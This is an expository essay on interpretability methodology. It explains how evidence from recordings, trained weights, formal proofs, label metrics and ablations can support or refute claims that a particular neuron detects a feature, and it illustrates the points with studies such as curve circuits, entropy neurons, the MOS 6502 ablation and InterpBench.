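A single response is about 30 times as likely if the cell responds to 50 things as if it responds only to the actress. But one striking cell is weak evidence, because researchers record from many cells and write about the most selective ones. The share of all recorded cells that respond to anything in the experiment is more informative. It should be about 1 per cent if every cell responds to one thing and 39 per cent if every cell responds to 50.

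In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used a probabilistic analysis of this kind and concluded that the recordings fit cells that each respond to roughly half a per cent of stimuli. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, that means 50 to 150 objects per cell. A later review, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, reports that units responded on average to 1 to 3 per cent of the pictures shown. It describes a sparse code as one in which a small group of cells represents each concept, with one cell per concept as the extreme case.

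The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that a grandmother cell can represent one person and still respond more weakly to similar people. The calculation can't rule this out, because it estimates only how many things excite the cell, not which ones or how strongly. Bowers's reading remains possible if the other 49 are mostly actresses who look like Aniston, but not if they include the Sydney Opera House and a spider and the cell responds to those as strongly as it does to her.

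The calculation also assumes that the pictures shown in the session are a random sample of what the patient knows. If they mostly show famous people, and the brain devotes more cells to famous people than to others, cells that represent only one thing would respond more often than the table implies. But showing that grandmother cells are possible doesn't show that they exist, and *The Value of Failure in Science* criticises Bowers's case for relying too much on their plausibility.

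The same reasoning applies to an artificial neuron that fires for one of n tested concepts. That result is most likely if the neuron responds to about one in n of all concepts. Researchers can test an artificial neuron on far more than 100 concepts, which makes undiscovered responses less likely. But if a neuron fires for one of 10,000 tested concepts and the network could represent a million, the best single estimate is that the neuron responds to about 100 of them.

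## What the trained weights can rule out

Arguments from architecture apply to every network of a given design, so they can rule out only what no such network could compute. The trained weights can rule out more for a particular neuron. They are known exactly and are the same for every input, so if they prevent the neuron from ever firing when a feature is present, no untested input can overturn that result.

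### Reading incoming weights

A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of each earlier neuron's activation times its weight, plus a constant called the bias. Each product is the earlier neuron's exact contribution on a given input. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used these products to find which part of a photograph made a neuron fire. In an image network, an earlier neuron has a separate weight for each nearby position, so the weights also have a spatial layout. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) show a car neuron whose weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

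"Windows" and "wheels" are names for what earlier neurons respond to. They don't appear in the weights, which are just numbers. Olah wrote in his slides that we can understand the weights only if we understand the neurons they connect. Voss and colleagues usually take the names from feature visualisations, so a misleading optimised image can cause us to misread the weights.

Even so, weights can help decide between explanations that recordings leave open. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other, each at its own orientation. Such a neuron might inherit its orientation from earlier neurons that already have one, or create it from earlier neurons that don't. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines the weights of one such neuron, 3a:110, and shows that many of the weights from a given earlier neuron are positive on the left and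 negative on the right. This layout is enough to create an orientation, so the neuron doesn't have to inherit one.

### A neuron that the weights keep silent

Let N be a ReLU neuron and X a feature, and assume the following:

- An earlier neuron, U, has an activation of at least 1 whenever X is present.
- The weight from U to N is −2.
- N has a bias of zero.
- N's other inputs together add at most 1.5.

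When X is present, N's pre-activation is at most

−2 × 1 + 1.5 + 0 = −0.5.

The ReLU turns this into zero, so N never fires when X is present, whatever else the input contains.

The critic can read the weight and the bias directly from the network, but the limit of 1.5 is harder to establish. It holds if three other neurons excite N with weights of 0.5 and none of their activations can exceed 1. A ReLU has no maximum, though, so the critic must either calculate a limit on those activations from the earlier weights or rely on the largest ones recorded so far, which a new input might exceed.

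The assumption about U is also an empirical claim, and a demanding one, because it requires U to reach a minimum activation on every instance of X. The assumption leaves some slack, since an activation of 0.75 is enough to keep N silent. But if U's activation drops to 0.7 on one unusual instance of X, the upper limit on N's pre-activation becomes −1.4 + 1.5 = 0.1, and N may fire.

Suppose the critic recorded U on 300 random instances of X and never saw an activation below 1. U could still fall below 1 on about 1 per cent of instances. Recording N itself on the same instances and finding it silent would have given an equally good limit on how often N fires. But with the weights, the critic can apply one claim about U to every neuron that U strongly inhibits. The argument from the weights also holds when X appears alongside things that were missing from the sample, provided that these don't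 reduce U's activation.

The argument is strongest when the critic can prove the claim about U. If U is in the first layer and X is an edge with a stated position, direction and contrast, the critic can calculate U's activation from the pixels. Nobody can define a dog head this way, so proving that N does not activate for dog heads would still depend on recordings of U.

A failed bound is not evidence that N fires. If the other inputs could add 3, the limit on the pre-activation would be 1, which doesn't rule out firing. But half of that 3 might come from a neuron for heads facing left and half from a neuron for heads facing right. If the two never fire together, the other inputs never add more than 1.5.

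In the gated neurons of Llama 3, a first sum of −0.5 or lower produces a factor between about −0.28 and 0, rather than exactly zero, and the neuron multiplies this factor by its second sum. The critic therefore has to bound the second sum too, and can then conclude only that the activation is small.

### Weights across several layers

To see how a neuron depends on neurons two layers back, researchers often multiply the weights along each path and add up the results, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between. Voss and colleagues call the sums expanded weights. For neuron 3b:208 of InceptionV1, which detects black and white at the centre of its receptive field, the expanded weights show that the neuron responds to an absence of colour there. Expanded weights also let researchers skip narrow layers whose neurons are often polysemantic.

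But an expanded weight of zero doesn't prove that an earlier neuron has no influence. Let L and R be 1 when there is fine detail on the left or right of a patch, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons in the next layer compute

M₁ = ReLU(L − R) and M₂ = ReLU(R − L),

and a later neuron adds them together. The expanded weight from L is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and the one from R is also zero. The neuron nonetheless responds to both:

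| L | R | M₁ | M₂ | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voss and colleagues found this in neuron 3b:345, which detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas in either direction. Fine detail excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. They suggest looking instead for the largest effect that the earlier neuron can have on the later one, across all inputs. In the example, when L is greater than R, a small increase in L raises the later neuron's activation by the same amount, so the largest effect is 1.

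Ignoring small weights can also lead researchers to wrongly conclude that a neuron doesn't represent a feature. They usually inspect only the largest weights, because a neuron may have thousands. If 200 neurons that respond to snouts each have an activation of 1 and connect to the neuron with a weight of 0.02, together they add 4 to its input, twice as much as one neuron with the same activation and a weight of 2. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of a neuron's function depends on its small weights.

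### Building curve neurons by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve neurons of InceptionV1 back through the weights (summarised by Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter). The earliest layers contain small edge detectors called Gabor filters. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into clearer lines and small curves, and finally into the curves of layer 3b. At each stage, the weights are positive where a shorter piece lies along the tangent of the larger shape. A neuron that detects an arch would have positive weights for rising lines on the left, flat lines at the top and falling lines on the right.

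This layout helps explain some of the weak responses in the behavioural tests. A straight edge matches the tangent of an arch at one point, so it should excite the neuron a little even if the neuron has no second function. Responses to straight edges therefore count against the neuron's specificity, but they are poor evidence that it is polysemantic.

The weights also help explain why the neuron doesn't fire for some curves. *Curve Detectors* reports that the lowest pre-activations of 3b:379 come from curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. Activations in the previous layer can't be negative, so only negative weights can push the pre-activation below the bias. Curves this far from the preferred orientation therefore inhibit the neuron.

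The whole circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but many repeat the same pattern at different rotations. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. One of the researchers then wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network, without looking at the original ones. According to Olah, this reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers. The artificial and natural curve neurons responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

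The reconstruction shows only that assembling lines and small curves is sufficient to produce such responses. A different set of weights could produce the same responses to drawn curves, and the natural neuron could have a second function that none of the drawings revealed.

Unlike the original network, the artificial one was not robust to changes in colour and texture, so the natural weights do something that the reconstruction left out. This may only make curve detection more reliable, but the comparison can't show that it has no other effect. To rule out a particular second function, such as a response to fur, a critic would have to look for positive weights from neurons that respond to fur, or bound those neurons' combined contribution.

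These ten neurons also don't account for all the curves the network represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve features missing from the known family of neurons. A critic who had searched only the neurons might have concluded that the network didn't represent those curves.

### Outgoing weights and logits

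A neuron in the last layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, which the unembedding, a matrix with one list of numbers for each token, then turns into logits. The neuron's logit weight for a token is therefore

logit weight = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_dv_d,

where the v's are the neuron's output weights and the u's are the token's list in the unembedding.

To test whether a neuron favours "dog" over "cat", we subtract one logit weight from the other. Say the difference is 0.01 and the neuron's activation is never more than 5. Its direct effect on the gap between the logits is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The odds of "dog" against "cat", meaning the ratio of their probabilities, equal e raised to the power of that gap. The neuron can therefore change the odds directly by a factor of at most

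e^0.05 ≈ 1.05.

If the two tokens were equally likely and no others were possible, this would raise the probability of "dog" from 50% to about 51.3%.

The bound refutes the claim that this neuron by itself directly decides between the two words. The neuron could still contribute as part of a group. A hundred such neurons could together change the gap by 5 and the odds by a factor of about 148. The bound also doesn't cover indirect effects, which matter especially in earlier layers, where later neurons can amplify a small signal. Even in the last layer, a neuron can have a large effect that its logit weights don't show.

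### Neurons that act through normalisation

Most language models rescale the residual stream before the unembedding. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The calculation with 0.01 treated this divisor as fixed, but the neuron can change it.

Suppose that the standard deviation is 1 without the neuron and that "dog" leads "cat" by 5 logits. The neuron adds its direct 0.05, but also writes large numbers in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores. These raise the standard deviation to 1.25, and the lead becomes

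(5 + 0.05) / 1.25 = 4.04.

The odds fall from about 148 to about 57, a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.05. The neuron has made the model less confident, but "dog" still ranks first.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that real models contain neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons that had unusually large output weights but almost the same effect on every logit. Training penalises large weights, so they are unlikely to persist unless they serve some purpose.

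They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens and measured how much the model's loss changed. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the LayerNorm scale at its value from the intact run. The share of the effect that passes through the scale is

1 − direct effect / total effect.

The direct and total effects differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small part of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

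The unembedding explains why. In GPT-2 Small it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on those logits. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

Small logit weights don't prove that a neuron is unused or represents nothing. An entropy neuron, which rescales the logits, may well carry information about how uncertain the model should be. On repeated text, for example, entropy neurons made the model less confident in continuing the repetition. Small logit weights still count against the more specific claim that the neuron promotes "dog" over "cat", because dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher. To limit the neuron's total effect too, a critic can use the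 size of its output weights and its maximum activation to calculate how much it could change the scale.

### Proving what a whole network does

The silent-neuron argument was a small proof from weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove claims about entire networks in a similar way. For their main task, they trained 151 small transformers with different random seeds to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

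The network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one proof runs it on all of them. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that relied on an explanation of the weights. Their explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The explanation allows a proof to skip most inputs. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, for instance, the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network answers correctly on the relevant sequences made from 40, 25 and at most one of the other numbers, it must also answer correctly on the original sequence. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with approximations and assume worst-case errors. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it sets the unexplained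 parts to the values that would most harm the network's performance.

They devised 102 proof strategies, which included these:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Approximate more of the calculation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

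A guarantee of 95.3 per cent means that the network fails on at most 4.7 per cent of all possible inputs. A finite sample can't prove a negative claim of this kind. The guarantee of 34.9 per cent is lower only because the proof is too crude to show how good the network is. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The strength of a guarantee is therefore some evidence about the explanation as well as the network.

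The main difficulty was that small unexplained errors accumulated in the bound. Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the combined matrix that determines attention. But if they approximated each of its component matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They couldn't explain why the errors didn't add up in practice, so the proof had to allow for the case where they did.

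### Proofs for networks with neurons

The networks in that study had an attention head but no ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The network adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but checked their description only by running the network on every input.

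Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mostly follows a single wave. Up to a constant factor, its activation is

ReLU[cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2 − φ)],

where k is the frequency of the wave and φ its starting point. Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate the area, which gives the logits for the answer. With this explanation, the researchers could bound the error of the approximation without trying all pairs of inputs. They report that the explanation also held for another 150 transformers.

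The formula shows that no single neuron detects a particular answer, such as 17. Fifty-nine pairs of inputs have that answer. As a runs through its 59 values, the first cosine is positive for about half of them and negative for the rest, while the second changes only in sign, which doesn't affect the count. The neuron therefore fires on 29 or 30 of the 59 pairs, unless the second cosine is zero. The same is true for every other answer, so knowing whether the neuron fires barely helps predict whether the answer is 17, and its precision as a detector of 17 is only about 1 in 59.

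This argument applies to a neuron that follows the formula exactly. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, one wave accounted for more than 96 per cent of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations, but the remainder could change whether a neuron fires on some pairs. How strongly the neuron fires also carries information about the answer, and computing the answer requires that information from many neurons at once. The neuron may therefore help compute 17 even though the argument rules out its being a detector for 17.

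Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had proposed different algorithms for such networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the case as an example of seemingly valid explanations that contradict each other. Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both studies had missed. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45 per cent of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, three times faster than they could have by running every input.

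Neither of the earlier explanations alone yielded a useful guarantee. This is good evidence that they were incomplete, but it doesn't prove them false, since a better proof might have obtained one from them. Similarly, the 55 per cent of networks for which the new explanation didn't guarantee 95 per cent might work differently, or the bound might just be too loose.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

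The networks in these three studies have a single layer of attention, a single hidden layer of neurons, or one of each. In deeper networks, worst-case errors can grow very quickly. Take a neuron with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and suppose that we know each input's activation only to within ε. If every error pushes in the same direction, the neuron's pre-activation is off by

100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε.

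If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a typical error is about √100 × 0.1 × ε = ε. After three such layers, the worst-case error is 1,000ε, while the typical error may still be near ε. An initial uncertainty of 0.001 becomes a worst-case uncertainty of 1, larger than the margin of 0.5 that kept neuron N silent.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates for the typical case. These could be much tighter, but a critic would lose the main advantage of a proof. An estimate that N probably stays inactive would not rule out unusual inputs that activate it, and neither would recordings.

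Polysemantic neurons earlier in the network cause a different problem, because they can undermine arguments that rely on the names of neurons. Suppose that a neuron has large positive weights only from neurons named "wheel" and "car body". If the "car body" neuron also fires for cat faces, a cat could make the later neuron fire even though no neuron named "cat" is connected to it. To rule out a response to cats, a critic needs to know everything that activates the earlier neurons, not just the names that researchers have given them. The bound on N isn't affected, because it requires only that U fires when X is present, whatever else U responds to.

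### Parts that look the same in different networks

Looking at one part of a network can mislead us even if we know all the network's weights. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that complete sequences of brackets. In a valid sequence, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Programs for this task usually keep a stack of open brackets, so a researcher might expect the network to have an attention head that always looks at the last open bracket, and might take the absence of such a head as evidence that the network doesn't track brackets.

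Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers can handle bracket sequences of any length even if it pays equal attention to every earlier position. Its first layer can supply the type and depth of each bracket, and the contributions of matching brackets can then cancel out, leaving information about the brackets that are still open. In experiments, networks with uniform attention reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

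Ordinary training also produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starts and measured how much their attention patterns differed on the same sequence. The average difference was 2.20 with positional information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the networks were at least 97 per cent accurate on sequences like those in training, and most of the patterns did not look like a stack. When the researchers restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference dropped to 0.24, so the variety depends heavily on the network's design.

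Another of their theorems concerns weights and isn't limited to brackets. We can choose any weight matrix in a sufficiently large transformer with random weights. With high probability, we can make the transformer closely approximate either of two smaller transformers by setting some of its weights to zero, and the chosen matrix will be the same in both versions. The proof works because some layers can pass their input on almost unchanged. If the chosen matrix belongs to such a layer, it reveals nothing about what the other layers do, so one version could detect dogs and the other cats.

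The theorem shows that such pairs of networks exist, not that ordinary training often produces them. It also concerns one matrix in isolation, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict attempts to understand whole circuits. The theorem doesn't affect the proof that N stays silent, because that proof combines N's weights with a claim about what activates U. Without that claim, U could respond to dog heads in one network and to wheels in another, with the same weight of −2 in both.

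## Trying the tests on units whose function is known

Suppose a critic tests 1,000 claims that a neuron detects some feature, and rejects 740 of them. If 200 of the claims were true and the test rejected 20 of those, nearly all the rejections are correct. If 900 were true and the test rejected 650 of those, most of the rejections are mistakes. The critic sees 740 rejections either way. The critic can't work out the test's error rate without knowing which claims were true, and nobody knows that for the hidden neurons in a trained network.

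Comparing a test with earlier findings can't show which is wrong when they disagree. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, resample-ablated the components of GPT-2 small on the task where the model completes a sentence with "Mary". Some components outside the published circuit changed the answer more often than some components inside it. The ablation could be misleading, or the published circuit could be wrong.

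*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recommends trying methods on networks whose explanation is already known. The simplest units with a known function are the output neurons of a classifier, because its designers assign each one a class before training. Researchers can also compile a written program into a network's weights, or train a network to follow a given program. Outside neural networks, they can test methods on an engineered device, such as a computer chip.

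### Eighteen metrics in one form

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that most scores for neuron labels can be computed from just two lists of numbers. The first, a, holds the neuron's activation on each input, and the second, c, records whether the label applies to that input. An input may be a whole picture, a pixel or a token, and the values in c may come from human raters, an existing dataset or a language model. This form covers 18 metrics from 19 studies.

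If both lists contain only ones and zeros, a · c is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires and the label applies. Dividing it by the sum of a gives precision, and dividing it by the sum of c gives sensitivity. The measure of overlap that Network Dissection uses, intersection over union, is

IoU = (a · c) / (Σa + Σc − a · c).

(Oikarinen and colleagues call precision "recall" and sensitivity "precision", as Huang and colleagues did.)

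Their example is a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo:

| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the right label, but "animal" has the same precision and "dog" has the same sensitivity. Only IoU singles out "pet".

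### Changing the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with the correct label for a neuron and deletes it from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra labels test adds the correct label to random other inputs until twice as many inputs have it. Both changes make the label wrong, so a useful metric should give the altered label a lower score.

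Take 100,000 pictures, 100 of which show a monarch butterfly, and a neuron that fires on exactly those 100. The scores are:

| Metric | Correct labels | Half of the labels deleted | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
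| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After the deletion, the neuron fires on 50 pictures that no longer count as monarchs. These pictures don't affect sensitivity. Informedness barely falls, because 50 false alarms among 99,950 pictures is a rate of only about 0.05%. Accuracy hardly changes in either test because monarchs are so rare.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of neurons in every test. Five metrics passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and sensitivity over all thresholds. When they added labels, precision did not fall for any neuron. When they deleted labels, sensitivity fell for only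 46 per cent of the real neurons. AUROC, in the form that compares activations on inputs with and without the feature, fell for 53 per cent. A critic who relied on sensitivity alone could therefore miss that a label is too narrow.

Correlation passes only if the inputs are a representative sample. When half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in the scoring of GPT-4's descriptions, adding labels lowered the correlation for only 60 per cent of real neurons.

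People confuse "dog" with "animal", not with a random set of pictures, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real narrower and broader categories. The same five metrics passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a metric could detect these large changes and miss subtler errors.

### Output neurons as a test

To find out how well the metrics pick the right label, Oikarinen and colleagues turned to output neurons and other units with assigned concepts. They scored every unit with every candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair came out on top, and guessing gives a result near 0:

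| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.67 |
| Correlation, with half the sample from the strongest activations | 0.66 |

Sensitivity did almost as well as F1 despite failing the missing labels test, probably because most of the wrong labels were unrelated classes rather than narrower versions of the right one. The ranking therefore depends on which wrong labels a researcher includes.

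The averages hide a flaw in cosine similarity. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition model, the result for cosine similarity fell below 0.05, while the other metrics did not change. The added constant has no functional importance, because the next layer's biases can cancel it. They recommend correlation instead, which subtracts each list's average before comparing the two lists.

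To estimate how often a test wrongly rejects correct labels, a critic needs a cut-off as well as a good ranking. Suppose the correct labels of 950 out of 1,000 output neurons have a correlation above 0.3. A critic who rejects every label below 0.3 would wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. But that rate holds only for output neurons. Training pushes them towards named classes, whereas a hidden neuron may follow its feature much more loosely, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the two kinds of neuron may differ systematically. Even for output neurons, we know which class the designers assigned but not how closely the neuron follows it. An output neuron for monarch butterflies may also fire for similar species, so its correct label can get a low score even when the metric works properly.

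### The Donkey Kong transistor

These sanity checks concern recorded activations. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied ablation to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip that an Atari games console used in a nearly identical version. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip. They then disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

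| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

Disabling any one of 186 transistors stops only one of the three games, but it would be wrong to name a transistor after the game it stops, such as "the Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor does a small part of a general operation such as addition, and the chip uses the same transistors for any program in its memory. Suppose that one of them helps carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next, and that only Donkey Kong needs this carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, but a program that calculates a tax bill may need the same carry.

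With only three games, such coincidences are likely. If a share q of all programs needs a certain transistor, and the three games are a random sample of programs, the chance that exactly one game fails is

3q(1 − q)².

If a third of all programs need a transistor, the chance that disabling it breaks exactly one of three games is 44 per cent. With 20 games, the chance that exactly one fails drops to 0.3 per cent. Ablation correctly showed that Donkey Kong can't start without the transistor, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" implies that no other program needs it. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which code the chip runs. A program that only does addition would quickly show that the supposed Donkey Kong transistor is part of an adder.

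The 1,565 transistors with no effect are just as easy to misread. The test ended at the first frame, so it would miss a transistor that the game needs only later, perhaps to update the score. It would also miss one that is already on whenever its state matters, because forcing it on changes nothing. Forcing transistors off might well have produced a different list.

Recordings from the chip were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. Jonas and Kording show five such transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting that brightness. They suspect that the transistors' activity and the pixel's brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

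The 186 false names refute the general inference that a part represents a task if, among the tasks tested, only that task needs it. But we can't use them to estimate how often ablation misleads researchers who study neural networks, because a processor differs from a network in many ways. For example, a small team designed the processor, and a transistor has far fewer inputs than a typical neuron.

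### Networks that follow a written program

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know which components carry out the program, so they can check whether a method finds them. But the compiled networks look very different from trained ones. As Gupta and colleagues point out, most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition.

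Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary weights to follow a known program. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the "Mary" task. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the new network, either an attention head or a whole layer of neurons. Besides training for correct answers, they repeated these steps:

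1. Run the program on two inputs, copy the value of one step from the second run into the first, and note the output.
2. Do the same in the network with the component assigned to that step, and adjust the weights so that its output matches the program's.
3. Copy the activation of an unassigned component in the same way, and adjust the weights so that the output stays correct.

Without step 3, unassigned components still affected the output even when the assigned ones matched the program perfectly. Including step 3 also produced weights much closer to those of an ordinary network than the compiled weights were.

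They then ablated one component at a time and measured how often the output changed. Zero ablation gave strange results in some of the networks:

| Network | Components | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 4 | assigned | 71–99% | 61–76% | 82–98% |
| Case 4 | unassigned | 0% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Case 8 | assigned | 0–100% | 0–79% | 35% |
| Case 8 | unassigned | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
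| Case 20 | assigned | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Case 20 | unassigned | 0% | 0% | 0–10% |

In case 20, zero ablation gave the reverse of the expected result. Zeroing the assigned components had no effect, but zeroing an unassigned one changed up to 10 per cent of outputs. In case 4, zeroing one unassigned component changed every output. Resample and mean ablation could also mislead. In case 8, neither had an effect when applied to one assigned component, although zeroing it changed 35 per cent of outputs.

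Resample ablation had an advantage in this comparison because the training used the same kind of replacement. Mean ablation is a somewhat more independent check, and in the 16 networks of the main evaluation it never changed more than 9 per cent of outputs when applied to an unassigned component. Whether zero ablation failed also depends on the claim being tested. Step 3 allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. If this changes the output, it correctly refutes the claim that the network works without the component, but it is a false alarm if the claim is only that the component carries no information about the input.

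Removing unassigned components together could also do harm that single ablations had not revealed. After Gupta and colleagues removed all of them from the network for case 3, only 29 per cent of its outputs were within 0.1 of the original value, though 84 per cent were within 0.25. They suggest that replacing so many components at once can push the activations outside their usual range.

They also used the benchmark to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on one connection at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients, did poorly. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training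 had continued until every intervention gave the right output. A version that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC. A critic who sees a gradient near zero should therefore run the ablation before concluding that a component has no effect.

### The same test on an untrained network

A researcher can check whether a test finds known features by running it on a network built to contain them. Running the test on a network with the same architecture but random weights shows whether the test also reports features that training never produced.

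Suppose 300 of 1,000 neurons in a trained network pass a test for "dog head". If 270 pass in the untrained network, a pass is only 1.1 times as common after training, so it is very weak evidence that a neuron has learned to detect dog heads. If only 10 pass in the untrained network, a pass is 30 times as common after training and is much stronger evidence.

This is a realistic concern. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can often find a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction in a network's activations by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. They also cite a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some gradient-based methods for highlighting the important parts of an input gave results that depended on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. That paper inspired the two label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues.

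A neuron with random weights can still respond to a real property of its input. If its weights happen to be larger for red than for green, it will respond more to strawberries than to lettuce. A test that detects this difference is correct about the neuron, but it gives no reason to think that training produced a strawberry detector.

The control can weaken the case for a detector claim, but it can't refute the claim. One of the 300 neurons may be an excellent dog-head detector even if 270 random neurons pass the same lenient test. A critic also needs the opposite control, which runs the test on output neurons with their correct classes. A test that rejects every label would never attribute a feature to a random neuron, but it would wrongly reject these correct labels too.

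### Whether the results carry over to trained networks

The obvious objection to built networks is that they are too simple. Each network in the benchmark performs one small task and, according to Gupta and colleagues, has too few features to show superposition. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a test gives the wrong answer on polysemantic neurons, which cause much of the trouble in language models. Its components are also attention heads and whole layers, so its exact percentages don't apply to single neurons.

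Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the right circuit in such simple networks won't find the right one in the largest language models either. This is plausible but not certain, because a built network can have its own difficulties. The unusual training may have caused the very small gradients, for example, in which case edge attribution patching could do better on an ordinary network.

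Whether a failure carries over to ordinary networks depends on its cause. Accuracy is insensitive to deleted labels because the feature is rare, and the same arithmetic applies to any network. The mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor came from testing too few tasks, which can happen just as easily with a language model. Zero ablation misled the experimenters at least partly because it removed constants, and ordinary networks contain neurons that never rest at zero. Successes carry over less well. Mean ablation separated assigned from unassigned components in almost all of the small networks, but their training had suppressed any influence from unassigned components, which ordinary training doesn't do.
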